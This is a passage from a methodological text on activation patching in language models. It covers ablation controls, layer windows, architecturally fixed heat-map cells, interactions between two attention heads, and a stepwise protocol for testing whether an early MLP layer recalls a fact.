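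The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and patches of unrelated states. Ablation usefully complements restoration, but the first MLP in GPT-2 small would probably pass both tests on almost any task. Repeating both tests on a task that uses the same token for a different purpose helps separate general processing of the token from computation specific to one task.

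Corrupting a different word can show whether the candidate position has gathered information from elsewhere. The researcher leaves the candidate token unchanged and patches its state, so recovery can't come from restoring the token itself. In a GPT-style model, the changed word must come before the candidate. Otherwise the candidate's state is the same in both runs and recovery is zero at every layer. A lack of recovery at one layer may only mean that the information arrives at a later layer.

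The window should start one layer wide and widen from there, so that the plots show whether a broad early band comes from the first MLP alone. A peak that appears only with wide windows remains ambiguous.

Finally, a heat map should mark the cells whose values the architecture fixes. In a GPT-style model with one corrupted token, and with the answer read from the last token, these are:

| Cells | Recovery |
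|---|---|
| Corrupted token at the embedding layer | 1 |
| All other tokens at the embedding layer | 0 |
| Tokens before the corrupted one, at every layer | 0 |
| Last token at the top layer | 1 |
| All other tokens at the top layer | 0 |

For an eight-token prompt in a 48-layer model with the third token corrupted, this fixes 110 of the map's 392 cells, more than a quarter. Hindupur and colleagues left out one such cell, where they would have frozen the attention output through which they wrote the patch.

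*Encoded Early, Used Late* patches information about how expert a conversation partner is and reads the result with a classifier. When the patch and the classifier are at the same layer, the effect should be 1, which provides a check on the code. The measured average was 1.01. With the classifier fixed at the last layer, the effect rose from 0.01 for patches at layer 8 to 0.86 at layer 36, and stayed above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of equal length produced no such rise. This control rules out vector size alone as the cause, but it can't rule out closeness to the classifier, because a random vector contains no information about expertise at any layer. Since the effect has to approach 1 near the last layer, the informative result is where the rise occurs.

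### Changing two heads at once

Researchers often combine the effects of separate patches into an account of a whole circuit. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this assumption by changing two heads at once.

Let A be an earlier head and B a later one, and suppose that the logit difference takes these values:

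| | B clean | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| A clean | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| A replaced | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With A clean, replacing B lowers the score by 0.5. With A replaced, it lowers the score by only 0.1. The change in B's effect is

(1.9 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 3.0) = 0.4

Patching one head at a time cannot measure this. It gives the top row, but when only A is patched, B recomputes its output from the altered input. The result generally matches neither value in the bottom row, where the researcher fixes B's output. Two accounts of the circuit can therefore predict the same result for every single-head patch but differ on the 0.4.

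Kadu and colleagues filled in the bottom row for the name task in GPT-2 small. A was one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and B was one of the heads that copy the answer. For each of 31 combinations of heads and prompt, they calculated the root-mean-square change in B's effect across the tested states. The median change was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. Single states could deviate more, and the largest deviation in each combination had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had preregistered.

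The comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Many control effects were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error, and the control heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the steering heads were in layers 7 and 8. Kadu and colleagues therefore treat the result as exploratory. It supports adding these particular effects when B's output is fixed, but it doesn't test how A changes B's output. The test also can't expose false localization by itself, because two patches that each undo part of the corruption could have effects that add.

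### A worked protocol

Suppose a model completes "The main river in Paris is the" with "Seine". A researcher replaces "Paris" with "Rome", restores one value at a time, and finds the highest recovery at "Paris" in layer 1, the first layer after the embedding. In a draft of the paper, the researcher claims that layer 1 recalls the river. The tests below start with the one that takes the least effort. If a test gives an outcome in the middle column, the researcher has reason to stop and report only that conclusion.

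| Test | Reason to stop | Reason to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Check what the patch replaced | It was the whole state. High recovery is expected, and only the handover layer is informative. | It was a single MLP or attention output. |
| Restore one layer at a time and score logit differences | The peak disappears, so it depended on the window or the probability curve. | The peak remains. |
| Ask about the language and the airport of Paris | The peak is equally high, so the layer supplies something that many questions use. | The peak is much higher for the river. |
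| Patch the value for "Paris" computed without context | It repairs as much, so the patch needs nothing from the rest of the prompt. | It repairs much less. |
| Keep "Paris", change "river" to "airport", and patch "Paris" | Nothing returns, so there is no sign that the patch carries information from "river". | "Seine" returns, so the patch carries information from "river". |
| Ablate the output and compare a shuffled perturbation of equal size | The damage is the same, so ablation gives no evidence that the model needs this content. | The real ablation does more damage. |

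Suppose patching the first MLP's output gives a recovery of 0.60 for the river. The same patch gives 0.58 for the language and 0.61 for the airport, so the researcher should stop at the third test. The researcher can claim that later layers rely on the first MLP to identify "Paris", but not that the MLP recalls the river. The fourth test would still be a useful check. If patching in the context-free value gave 0.57, only 0.03 of the recovery would depend on the rest of the prompt.

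If a peak passed all six tests, the researcher could write in the draft that layer 1 combines "Paris" with "river" and that the model uses the result. Claiming that layer 1 also recalls "Seine" would need more evidence, because a later layer might turn that combination into "Seine". To test this, the researcher could repeat the patch with the later MLPs at "Paris" and at the last token fixed to their average outputs over ordinary text. If "Seine" still returned, those MLPs would not be needed to retrieve it, and attention would be the main remaining alternative to layer 1. If it did not return, either those MLPs do the retrieval or fixing their outputs has disrupted the model. Repeating the test with the same number of MLPs fixed at other tokens would help distinguish these two explanations.
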